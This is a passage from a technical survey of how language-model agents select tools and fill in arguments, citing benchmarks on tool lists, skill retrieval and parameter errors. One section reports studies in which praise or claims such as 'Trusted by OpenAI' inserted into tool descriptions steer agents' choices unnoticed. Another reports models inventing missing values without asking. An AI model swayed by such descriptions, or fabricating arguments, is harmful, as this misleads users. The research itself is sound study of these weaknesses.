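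Many of the failures happened because the researchers changed the hidden state only once, at the last layer, where a change affects only the next token. Four of the skills were `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. When the change pushed a weather request towards the news skill, it raised the score of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then finished the name as `get_weather`. This rules out the 12 pairs within the group. Each of the other 11 skills can reach only one of the four `get_` names, which rules out 33 more, so at most 165 of the 210 pairs could switch. The eight models switched 72–99% of those. The calendar library's five names all begin with different words, so it would avoid the problem until someone added a name that repeats a first word, such as `create_reminder`.

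At the last layer, the method seems only to raise the score of a name's first token, which reveals little about how the model chooses. In the middle layers of the three models that the researchers studied closely, the difference between tool vectors switched more calls than a direction built only to raise the target name's score. When they removed the part of this difference that raises the score, 92–100% of the switches in those layers remained, compared with at most two at the last layer. Some information about the choice is therefore present before the model prepares to write the name.

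Predicting a model's choice of skill from its hidden state is harder to interpret than changing that choice. A sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into numbers representing its meaning, predicts the required skill about as well from the user's request alone. Accurate predictions from the hidden state may therefore reflect only what the request is about, rather than a decision. Wu and colleagues tested this more sharply by shuffling the list of skills, which leaves the request unchanged but sometimes changes the model's answer. For Gemma 3 4B, the prediction from the hidden state followed the changed answer 172 times and went against it 75 times. For Qwen3 4B, the count was 76 each way. Llama 3.1 8B, at 92 to 80, missed the threshold the team had set in advance.

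Wu and colleagues also used the vectors to predict errors. A request such as "Move Ana to Friday" might be almost equally close to `cancel_event` and `create_event`. The smaller the difference in closeness between the two nearest skills, the more likely the call was to be wrong. On the Berkeley benchmark, this signal had an AUROC of 0.74–0.79 in three models. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong call has a smaller difference than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

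This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on lists where at least two skills had example requests. Checking whether a list has this property predicts errors at 0.72–0.75 without using a model. Within those lists, the signal scored only 0.51–0.63. Scoring the full name of every candidate, much as SayCan scored its labels, and comparing the top two predicted errors better, at 0.84–0.89, but took more than twice as long as reading the prompt.

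### Choosing between equivalent skills

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of GPT or Claude models, but they can vary the prompt and count which skills the models pick. The cleanest test offers two skills that do the same job, so neither choice is wrong and any preference comes from how the skills are presented. Overlapping skills are common in practice, because an agent connected to several MCP servers may have three ways to send an email.

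In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took requests from the Berkeley benchmark that need one skill and offered the model two copies of that skill. They edited one copy's description and ran every request with the copies in both orders. Each cell in the table gives the share of requests for which the model called the edited copy correctly, then the share for the original. The two shares can add up to more than 100% because a model may call both copies.

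| Added to one description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| That it is the most effective function and the model should call it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| That its developers actively maintain it | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| A usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| "Developed by Google" | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| That over 100,000 users trust it | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
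| Several such edits together | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

GPT-4.1 responded to every edit, including the addition of a famous company's name, while Qwen2.5-7B ignored company names and user numbers. OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before it answers, but it was still the most sensitive of ten models to the claim that a skill was the most effective. It also called the copy labelled "Trusted by OpenAI" in 76.0% of cases, against 8.8% for the original. The models completed about as many requests correctly as they did before the edits, so a user would have seen no difference.

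Third-party descriptions can steer an agent's choice of skill. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), which fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance, tested praise that makes no checkable claim, such as calling a weather service "world-class". Four kinds of praise together raised a skill's share of picks by 44 percentage points in GPT-5.4-nano and 43 in GPT-5.4-mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast, did no better than one superlative. The results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the phrases contain no real information.

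The **order** in which skills are listed affects the choice even when their descriptions are identical. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 correctly called the first of two identical copies in 80.2% of requests and the second in 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found the same bias in five newer models. Given two skills for placing an order that differed only in their names, all five picked the first in 92–100% of trials. But one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time in Wang's exploratory trials. The studies used different skills and prompts, so the direction of the bias probably depends on the setup as well as the model.

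With more than two real services, both the service and its position play a part. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable web services, such as weather forecasts, with 100 requests for each group. They rotated the list so that every service came first once for each request, and measured how far a model's picks were from an even split:

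$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

Here $P_i$ is the share of picks that went to service *i*, and *K* is the number of services. With five services, an even split scores 0 and always choosing the same one scores 0.8. Seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the researchers applied the same formula to positions in the list, scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Position influenced the models' choices more in groups where no service stood out. Most of the models favoured the same services.

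Some of that shared preference may come from training data. The team trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service. This raised the service's share of picks from 0.6% to 12.8%, but it was still far from the most-picked service.

**The schema** also affects the choice of skill, which is surprising because the model writes the name before any argument. Among 169 skills called `send_email` in public MCP directories, Li and colleagues found 78 different sets of parameters. They wrote pairs and larger groups of skills that differed in one respect at a time and separated its effect from that of position with a standard model of choice:

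$$\Pr(\text{pick } i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is 1 if skill *i* has the feature under test and 0 if not, β is the strength of the feature, and $\gamma_i$ is the advantage of being in position *i*. Among the clear effects in groups of three, the median size of β was 3.82 for changes to the schema, which multiplies the odds of a pick by about 46, and 1.48 for changes to the server's name, which multiplies them by about 4. Descriptions that explained the parameters also helped, while skill names rarely mattered.

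Renaming an email skill's `to` parameter `recipient_id` cut the skill's share of picks to between 1% and 10%, but renaming it `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. This is probably because the requests gave email addresses, while `recipient_id` suggests an internal code. The drop disappeared when both versions had the same parameter description. The calendar library's `send_message` uses `recipient_id`, so models might choose a competing skill with a `to` parameter whenever a request includes an address. The models also preferred separate parameters to a single object containing them all.

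Blankenstein and colleagues had found parameters to be the least influential part of a skill. The results probably disagree because Blankenstein's group scrambled the text describing the parameters, whereas Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure.

These preferences can lead a model to choose a skill that doesn't fit the request. When a request asked for a copy to a second person and only one skill had a `cc` parameter, all five models that Li and colleagues tested picked that skill every time, even when it was listed second. But when the skill also had `recipient_id` in place of `to`, three of them picked it only 53–67% of the time. Wang found a similar failure when a skill's description praised the skill. GPT-5.4-nano never chose a skill that covered the wrong region or language, however lavish the praise. But when the skill's numerical limit was too low for the task,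 praise raised its share of picks from 16% to 51%. In the calendar version of this test, the user needed a booking for 40 people, and one skill allowed only five. The model picked that skill in 5% of trials without praise and 35% with it. The larger GPT-5.4-mini made no mistakes on the calendar task, but it did on web search.

Shuffling the list for each request counters the model's preference for certain positions but not its other preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues asked a smaller model which services could handle the request, then had a program choose among those at random. The smaller model almost never included an unsuitable service, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Choosing at random spreads requests evenly, but it sends as many to a slow service as to a fast one.

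Wang's remedy was to move the skills' limits from prose into structured fields, with no praise beside them. GPT-5.4-nano then picked the capable skill in 88% of trials with a numeric limit, up from 49% when the prose included praise. Prose without praise had already scored 84%, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. A warning in the system message that some of the tools belonged to commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

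## What happens when the library grows to thousands of skills?

The calendar library's five definitions fit easily in a prompt, but an assistant connected to a whole company's software may have hundreds. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example with five MCP servers, for GitHub, Slack and three monitoring services. Together they offer 58 typed skills, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. A sixth server, for the project tracker Jira, adds about 17,000, and Anthropic has seen definitions use as many as 134,000.

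A longer list also contains more similar skills, such as Anthropic's example of `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, which a model can easily confuse. According to the *Tool search tool* page in Anthropic's current documentation, Claude gets worse at picking the right skill once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from, though the page gives no measurements. The agent also has to consider the list while it works on the task. In experiments with instruction skills, agents with long lists often stopped opening any skills.

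### Long lists of typed skills

For *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) at IBM took 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and added unrelated functions to each request's function list. The lists ran from 8,192 to 120,000 tokens, or about 49 to 741 functions. The team also varied the position of the correct function in the list.

On the simplest requests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% at best to about 75% at worst, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 93% to about 20%. Mistral Large often made no usable call when the list was longest. Once, it worked out a triangle's area from its dimensions in prose instead of calling the function for it. Another time, it named a function `prime_factors` when the list had `get_prime_factors`.

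The position of the right function mattered more as the list grew. With the longest list, BitAgent-8B, a small model trained for function calling, scored from 12% to 57% on the same simple requests, depending on where that function was. Several models did best when it came late in the list, while one of IBM's own Granite models did worst when it was in the middle. With short lists, the typical mistake was a wrong argument, but with long ones models produced many more malformed calls.

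These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The design also doesn't isolate the cause, because each added function both lengthens the prompt and gives the model another wrong option. Length alone can reduce accuracy. In a separate test, the researchers asked questions about data that a call had returned, so the model had no list of functions to choose from. As the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 74% to 35%.

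### Loading on demand

Instruction skills avoid most of this token use because the agent starts with only their names and descriptions, and opens a SKILL.md file when it seems relevant. In the experiments described below, a thousand names and descriptions took about 36,000 tokens, or 36 per skill, while the typed skills in Anthropic's example averaged about 950 tokens each. Libraries of this size are realistic, as one public listing grew from 2,179 instruction skills to 40,285 in three weeks at the start of 2026.

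The saving depends on the agent opening the right files, because no separate step chooses the skills. The `team-meetings` file from the calendar example helps only if the model opens it while looking for a slot with Ana. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) call this implicit routing and test how well it works as the library grows.

They used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies each task with instruction skills written for it and a program that checks the result. The tasks come with one to seven of these needed skills, 2.5 on average. The researchers always kept them in the library and added 10, 100 or 1,000 irrelevant ones, drawn at random from more than 20,000 in a public marketplace. Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted every task three times at each size. If *G* is the set of needed skills and *L* the set that the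 agent opened, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap L|}{|G|}$$

The table averages the three models. A task counts as solved if at least one of a model's three attempts passes.

| Irrelevant skills added | Recall of needed skills | Runs that opened no skill | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

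The agents rarely opened a wrong skill in place of the right one. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, only 7% of runs opened any skill the task didn't need, and about half of those opened a close substitute, such as `excel` for `xlsx`. Mostly the agents attempted the task without opening any skill, as GLM-5 did in 65% of its runs.

An agent can complete a task without opening the relevant instruction skill, but not without calling the typed skill the task requires. If the calendar assistant never calls `create_event`, the meeting isn't booked and the user finds out. An assistant that skips `team-meetings` still books the meeting, but perhaps at a time the team avoids, such as 16:00 on a Friday.

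This also explains why the share of tasks solved fell less than recall. Without any skills, the three models solved 27%, 34% and 27% of the tasks, so the skills had added only about 22 points. The 1,000 irrelevant skills removed 13 of those points, or 58%, which is close to the 63% proportional drop in recall. With 100 irrelevant skills, though, the agents lost more than a quarter of their recall but only two points of task success, so a developer who tracked only completed tasks would have noticed almost nothing. Counting a task as solved after one success in three attempts also hides some failures.

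Liu and colleagues ran a smaller check on 37 of the tasks with three proprietary models. As the number of irrelevant skills grew from 0 to 1,000, recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 still solved 62.2% of the tasks with the large library, compared with 64.9% with the small one, so a drop in recall can be harder to see in a more capable model's task success. Newer models from all three companies are now available.

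### Why agents stop opening skills

The agents could usually recognise the skills they failed to open. When Liu and colleagues gave the same models the same task and the full list of 1,000 irrelevant skills, but asked them only to name the useful ones, recall was 73.9%. For GLM-5 it was 82.5%, compared with 20.9% when the model also had to do the task. Choosing did get harder as the list grew, since recall was 98.4% without the irrelevant skills, but that drop of about 25 points is much smaller than the drop when models also had to do the task.

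The researchers then tested whether the length of the list or its content caused the problem, using ten of the tasks and 1,000 irrelevant skills. They replaced each irrelevant skill's name, description and file location with placeholders of about the same length, which kept the prompt long but removed the meaning of those skills. In a further round, they masked only some of these fields and ran each model once per task instead of three times.

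| Irrelevant skills on the ten tasks | Recall of needed skills |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| 1,000, unchanged | 18.6% |
| 1,000, names masked | 43.7% |
| 1,000, locations masked | 47.5% |
| 1,000, names and locations masked | 51.7% |
| 1,000, descriptions masked | 63.3% |
| 1,000, everything masked | 63.9% |

Masking the descriptions alone recovered nearly as much as masking everything. This rules out length as the main cause, at least at about 36,000 tokens. It is less clear how the descriptions interfere, because masking also made the needed skills easy to spot by leaving them as the only ones with a readable description.

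Liu and colleagues think skill descriptions act partly as instructions. The description of `team-meetings`, for example, tells the agent to use the skill "when the user wants to book or cancel one", so a thousand such descriptions give the agent a thousand conditions to watch for while it works. When the model's only job is to choose a skill, it can treat the same sentences as text to match against the request. This is the researchers' interpretation of the agents' behaviour, since they did not look inside the models.

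Adding an instruction to consider skills before starting raised recall on the ten tasks from 18.6% to 44.6%, but the agent still didn't always load the skills it planned to use. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills, for a vehicle's control system, motion and performance measures, but opened only the first, and the run failed. The plans also included 39.9% of the needed skills, compared with 70.6% when the models were asked just to choose skills.

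### Choosing before the work starts

If doing the task interferes with choosing skills, a harness can pick a short list first and show the agent only those skills. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, each passing at most five instruction skills to the agent. The agent still had to open a skill before using it.

**Embedding retrieval** needs no language model at the moment of choice. A sentence encoder, also called an embedding model, turns each skill's name and description into a vector and does the same for the task. The program ranks skills by cosine similarity,

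$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

where *q* is the task's vector and *d* is the skill's, and passes on the top five. It is cheap, and embedding everything in the study cost less than a dollar. But one vector for a whole task can reflect one part of it and miss the others. Someone who asks the assistant to move a meeting and tell everyone about it may get five calendar skills and none for messages.

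**Preselection by a model** is a separate call to a language model, which reads the task and the full list of skill names and descriptions and returns up to five names. It worked best with around 100 irrelevant skills, where it raised recall from 53.3% to 73.0% and the share of tasks solved from 49.4% to 54.9%. With 10,000, the list was too long for the method to be practical.

**The hybrid** combines the two. A model first writes several short search queries, each for a different ability the task might need. The program merges the best matches for each query into a pool of about 100 candidates, and a second model call picks up to five of them. With 10,000 irrelevant skills in the library, the pool included every needed skill for 86.2% of tasks, compared with 78.0% for a single query that retrieved the same number of candidates.

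| Method | Tasks solved, 1,000 added | Tasks solved, 10,000 added | Recall of needed skills, 1,000 added | Tokens per run, 1,000 added | Median wait before starting, 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preselection | 38.6% | not tested | 27.4% | 1,966,000 | none |
| Embedding retrieval | 46.5% | 41.5% | 58.6% | 503,000 | not measured |
| Preselection by a model | 51.6% | not tested | 62.0% | 547,000 | 19 seconds |
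| Hybrid | 52.8% | 50.4% | 67.1% | 554,000 | 41 seconds |

Preselection saves many tokens because without it the harness resends the whole list at every step. The waits were measured in different test periods, so they are only roughly comparable. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, both methods that use a language model brought the share of tasks solved back to about what it was with no irrelevant skills. With only 10, the agents solved 54.3% of tasks without preselection and 48.0% to 53.7% with it, so preselection has little benefit for a small library.

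Preselection can also remove a skill that the agent needs later. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the hybrid kept an average of 1.97 of the 2.52 skills needed per task, embedding retrieval 1.85 and the model 1.78. Three of the 82 tasks had more than five needed skills, so a limit of five could never cover them. Which skill is missing also matters, since embedding retrieval kept more of the needed skills than the model did but led to fewer solved tasks.

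In the calendar example, a preselector would reasonably choose `search_contacts`, `find_free_slots` and `create_event` for a booking with Leo. If Leo had no free time and the user replied "then just send him a message", the agent would have no messaging skill available. Liu and colleagues suggest that future systems revisit the selection during the task.

### A search tool that the agent calls itself

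Another approach lets the agent look for skills whenever it needs one. Anthropic released a tool search feature for typed skills in November 2025. The developer still sends every definition with each request, but marks most of them as deferred, and the request then goes through these steps:

1. The API gives Claude the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any skills that the developer chose not to defer. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most used.
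2. When Claude needs something else, it calls the search tool with either a text pattern or a plain-language query. For a plain-language query the API uses BM25, a standard method that ranks entries by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.
3. The API searches the names, descriptions and parameters of the deferred skills, and returns up to five matches unless Claude asks for more.
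4. The API adds the full definitions of the matches to the conversation, and Claude calls one of them as usual.

In Anthropic's example, tool search cut a prompt with more than 50 typed skills from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large libraries, it raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't describe the tests, but the smaller gain for the newer model suggests that long lists had become less of an obstacle. The current documentation recommends tool search for libraries with at least ten skills or more than 10,000 tokens of definitions, and allows up to 10,000 deferred skills per request.

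OpenAI's *Tool search* describes an equivalent for GPT-5.4 and later models. It adds newly found definitions at the end of the prompt so that the provider can reuse its processing of everything before them. OpenAI tested the feature on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark, with 36 servers connected. *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that it cut token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy. The reduction is smaller than Anthropic's, perhaps because a token count for a whole task includes the work as well as the definitions.

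The first search for a skill adds a round trip through the model. In a long conversation, the harness may compress older messages to save space. Anthropic warns that this can remove skills Claude has already found, so Claude has to search again.

A search can also miss the right skill. Arcade, a vendor of skills for agents, loaded about 4,000 typed skills and checked whether Anthropic's search returned the right one for 25 everyday requests. It did so for 14 with text patterns and for 16 with BM25. The search found the Google Calendar skill for creating an event, but missed the Gmail skill for sending an email and the Slack skill for posting a message. Many skills in a library that size probably mention sending or messages, and the search returns only a few. The sample is small and Arcade sells competing technology, but a miss is serious because Claude can't call a skill whose definition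 it never receives. Anthropic advises developers to write descriptions with the words users would use, start the names of related skills with the same prefix, and list the available categories in the system message.

Searching during the task avoids the problem of the missing message skill, because the agent can search again when the user changes the request. But the agent has to realise that it should search. In Liu and colleagues' study, which did not include a search tool, agents often failed to open instruction skills that were already listed for them.

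In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Luo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make this decision for instruction skills. The model writes a short description of the skill it needs, a search engine returns the closest match, and the model continues with that skill's text in its context. The training examples came from a stronger model, which demonstrated a search only on questions that the small model couldn't answer on its own. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Average performance on five benchmarks rose by 67% for Qwen3-4B and by 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared several search methods and found that only part of each improvement in retrieval led to better answers, since a model may find the right skill and still apply it badly.

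### Skills that depend on other skills

All these searches compare each skill with the request separately. A request to book a meeting resembles `create_event` far more than `search_contacts`, although the booking needs both. *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) stores the relations between instruction skills in a graph, because these skills have no schema to show that one skill's output supplies another's input. A link can record that one skill depends on another, is a narrower version of it, works well with it, does much the same job or conflicts with it.

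A language model builds the first version of the graph from the skills' text. When the agent searches the graph, it gets three lists: the five skills closest to its query, the skills linked to those within two steps, and any that conflict with them. The agent then chooses which to open. After a task, it can add or correct links based on what happened. A program rejects changes that would make skills depend on each other in a circle or give a pair contradictory links.

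Bai and colleagues compared SkillDAG with Graph of Skills, an earlier system that also uses a graph but chooses the skills for the agent. With a library of 37 skills on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, MiniMax-M2.7 completed 67.1% of 140 tasks with SkillDAG and 52.9% with Graph of Skills. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 93.6% with either. With 1,000 skills on SkillsBench, MiniMax-M2.7 scored 27.3% with SkillDAG and 18.7% with Graph of Skills, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 36.8% and 34.4%. The SkillsBench figures for Graph of Skills come from its earlier paper, not a new run.

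The graph seems to account for little of the gain. The researchers gave the MiniMax agent a search tool that returned only the closest matches, without links. With this tool, the agent completed 87 of the 140 household tasks, compared with 74 for Graph of Skills. Adding the graph brought the total to 89, and letting the agent edit the graph brought it to 94. So 13 of the 20 additional tasks came from letting the agent search for itself. On SkillsBench, the needed skills appeared in the top five results about as often with 2,000 skills in the library (74.7%) as with 200 (78.2%), but that ranking used embedding similarity without the links.

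Because of the extra control, SkillDAG used about 150,000 input tokens per household task, 2.4 times as many as Graph of Skills, although the agent took 15% fewer actions in the simulated house.

A list of useful skills also leaves open how many the task needs and in what order. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, trained a small network called SkillComposer to predict an ordered sequence of instruction skills before the agent starts. For a request to count the days on which rivers in Michigan flooded, it should predict three skills, which fetch the flood thresholds, download the water levels and compare the two. The network picks one skill at a time and takes its earlier picks into account, until it picks a stop symbol. At step *t* the score of skill *i* is

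$$\tilde{\ell}_t(i) = \ell_t(i) + \alpha\,\bar{r}_i + \beta\,\sigma_i$$

The first term is the network's score given the skills already chosen. The second measures how many distinctive words the task shares with the skill's description, and the third estimates whether the skill belongs anywhere in the sequence. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. Almost all of the 9,872 training examples were synthetic.

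Zhao and colleagues tested the predictions with two coding agents on 75 SkillsBench tasks, three attempts each, with a library of 196 instruction skills.

| Skills given to the agent | GPT-5.2-Codex: attempts passed | GPT-5.2-Codex: input tokens | Gemini 3 Pro: attempts passed | Gemini 3 Pro: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 0.94 million | 25.8% | 0.99 million |
| All 196 | 29.3% | 1.27 million | 38.7% | 1.33 million |
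| Top three from embedding retrieval | 44.0% | 1.09 million | 41.8% | 1.14 million |
| SkillComposer's sequence | 45.3% | 1.03 million | 44.0% | 1.08 million |
| The needed skills, chosen by hand | 51.1% | 1.12 million | 48.4% | 1.18 million |

SkillComposer and embedding retrieval both did much better than giving GPT-5.2-Codex the whole library, but SkillComposer's lead over embedding retrieval was only about three attempts in 225 for GPT-5.2-Codex and five for Gemini. The comparison also doesn't show whether ordering the skills helped, because SkillComposer chose different skills too. On 65 real tasks kept out of training, SkillComposer predicted exactly the right set for 20%, compared with about 11% for the best simple retrieval methods.

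SkillComposer can output only the 196 skills it was trained on. It would need frequent retraining to keep up with a registry that adds thousands of skills in a month, whereas an embedding search needs only one new vector for each new skill.

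## How does a model fill in the parameters, and where do the values go wrong?

Once the model has named a skill, it writes a value for each parameter, and those values come from different places. In the earlier example, a user wrote on Monday 7 December 2026, "Set up half an hour with Leo next Tuesday afternoon". To book the meeting, the model filled in these arguments.

| Argument | Value | Where the model got it |
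|---|---|---|
| `name` | Leo | Copied from the request |
| `date` | 2026-12-15 | Resolved from "next Tuesday" and the current date in the prompt |
| `duration_minutes` | 30 | Converted from "half an hour" |
| `attendee_id` | `c_031` | Fetched by `search_contacts` |
| `start_time` | 14:00 | Fetched by `find_free_slots`, which returned two afternoon times; the model took the earlier one by default |
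| `title` | Meeting with Leo | Absent from the request, so the model made it up |

The model can safely invent a title, but if the request had left out the day, an invented date would put a meeting in Leo's calendar that nobody asked for. The schema lists both `title` and `date` as required, and JSON Schema has no keyword to mark which values the model may invent, so the skill's author has to explain the difference in a description.

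Defaults can also come from preferences the user stated earlier. *TAPS* (Taktasheva and Dalton, 2025) gave models a request, the user's relevant preferences and the documentation of the available skills. GPT-4o produced exactly the expected calls for 50.4% of requests, although it scored 84.4 out of 100 on individual arguments, because one wrong value makes the whole output count as wrong. In the outputs checked by hand, models tended to rely on either the request or the preferences and neglect the other. Labelling each preference with the skill and parameter it belonged to helped the smaller models. When GPT-4o wrote the labels, exact matches rose from 42.2% to 51.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 30.7% to 42.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. GPT-4o gained only about one point from its own labels.

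### Five kinds of wrong argument

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted such mistakes into five types. They read transcripts of ToolLLaMA, the open model from the ToolLLM project, and added categories until new transcripts fit the existing ones. The calendar examples here are for `create_event`.

| Failure type | What the model does | Calendar example | Would a validator reject it? |
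|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Leaves out a value the task needs | Omits `attendee_id`, so Leo gets no invitation | No, because the parameter is optional |
| Redundant information | Sets an optional value that the user didn't ask for | Adds Leo's id to an hour the user wanted alone | No |
| Invented parameter name | Uses a parameter that the skill doesn't have | Adds `end_time` | Yes |
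| Task deviation | Gives a value that doesn't fit the request | Books the 8th instead of the 15th | No |
| Specification mismatch | Gives the right value in the wrong type, range or format | Writes "half an hour" for the duration, or "2 pm" for the start | Yes for the duration, no for the start time, which can be any string |

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a similar list called ToolScan, which has separate types for wrong argument names, wrong values and wrong data types. In practice the types often overlap, and more than half of the failed runs that Xiong and colleagues collected showed several of the five types at once.

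### What sets off each failure

To find the causes, Xiong and colleagues collected 600 runs for each of four models and treated each model's original calls as the correct answers. They then altered one input at a time and reran the model. They used 15 kinds of alteration: six to the skill's documentation, four to the user's request and five to the results of earlier calls. This gave 9,000 altered runs per model.

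The table shows how often the altered runs contained a task deviation.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field names in results put in camel case | 19.0% | 20.2% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| A value in the request replaced by a complicated description | 27.3% | 28.2% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| Wrong data types in the documentation | 46.0% | 49.0% | 14.2% | 37.8% |
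| First value removed from the request | 58.2% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 55.2% |

Changing `eventId` to `event_id` or back shouldn't affect what a model books, so the first row is probably close to how often each model ordinarily disagrees with its own earlier run. Compared with that rate, several of the documentation changes had little effect on the two OpenAI models. Removing the descriptions of required parameters, for example, left GPT-4o-mini at 15.8%. The missing-value row stands out in every column.

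Wrong data types in the documentation were also the main source of specification mismatch. They raised it to between 20.5% and 24.0%, while no other alteration took it above 8%. This error rate partly measures how closely a model follows its documentation, because a model that relies on a false type will write values in that type. Missing information rose most when the researchers deleted parameter descriptions, reaching 22.2% for ToolLLaMA and 15.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Redundant information had no single clear cause.

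Invented parameter names never exceeded 3.7%, whatever the researchers changed, and they concluded that this failure comes from the model itself. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) suggests a different reading. In the study, models wrote JavaScript requests to Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. In one version of the test, the prompt already contained the address of the right operation, so the model only had to add the arguments. The open models got 26% of 395 tasks right on average, and 39% of their answers used a parameter that the service doesn't have.

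The models in that test had no documentation and had to recall the names from training. Xiong's team garbled the documentation but left the parameter names visible, so their models could copy them. When Maninger and colleagues added retrieved documentation to the prompt, the models invented parameters less often. The share of correct answers still fell by 3% in relative terms, because the models now filled in optional parameters that the task didn't need. The calendar library has a single optional parameter, but an operation in a real service can have dozens.

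### Measurements on newer models

Maninger's open models date from 2023 and 2024, and so do most of Xiong's. On *MultiCAT-Bench*, a set of 3,789 test cases generated with GPT-5 models, ten models supplied about 90% of the expected arguments, and about 93% of the arguments they supplied were correct. A call with several arguments is less likely to be entirely correct than any single argument is. If each of the five arguments in Leo's booking had a 93% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right about 70% of the time. The benchmark deliberately includes hard categories, so a simple booking should succeed more often.

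Newer models break the schema less often than they use a valid value badly. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when skills change after release. In the version histories of 515 MCP servers, the latest release had modified 32.5% of the original skills and removed another 22.1%. The researchers had a language model rewrite 123 servers over five rounds, with instructions to keep their original functions, and gave agents the same 201 tasks before and after. On a scale of 1 to 10, graded by another model, GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7.15 to 6.77.

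In the three strongest models, schema violations and invalid parameter names hardly increased, but planning errors and misreadings of results each rose by about a third. One task asked for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, the agent made a direct call and got tickets for all the trains between the two cities. The rewritten description of the departure parameter mentioned that another skill could look up station codes, so the agent searched between one station in each city. Every argument in that search was a real station code in the right format, but the agent missed trains from the other stations, and its grade fell from full marks to 5.

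Giving GPT-5.4 a memory module raised its grade to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. Prompting it to reflect on its mistakes or to plan first helped a little less.

### When the value is missing

Suppose the user writes only "Set up half an hour with Leo". The assistant can look up Leo's id, but no skill returns the day the user wants, so it can either ask or invent a date.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Ask* that models of that period tended to invent missing parameter values. They had ten volunteers write a request for each of 100 real web services, then sorted the faulty requests by type. Of these, 56.0% left out essential information, 17.3% contained an error such as a mistyped password, 15.3% asked for something the service couldn't do, and 11.3% were ambiguous, such as one giving a film title that several films share. They built a benchmark, NoisyToolBench,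 by rewriting 200 clear requests so that each had one of these faults.

The researchers added a step before each call. The prompt told the model to compare the request with the documentation, ask the user about anything missing, and make no call until it had an answer. Across eight models, this beat the standard prompts. The researchers also counted irrelevant and repeated questions, since an assistant can avoid inventing values by asking the user about every detail. They attributed the invented values to next-token training, which rewards plausible continuations, but did not test that explanation.

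Xiong and colleagues found the same behavior a year later. After they deleted a value from a request, the model produced a wrong one in 42% to 59% of runs. Their agents received a single message and had no user to question, so a model that called the skill could match the answer key only by luck or by finding the value elsewhere, which sometimes happened. If a request for "Japanese language (ja)" lost the code, the model could still supply "ja" from the remaining words, and in other cases it called a second skill to look up the missing value. The figures therefore measure how often models went ahead with a guess, but not how often they would have asked a real user.

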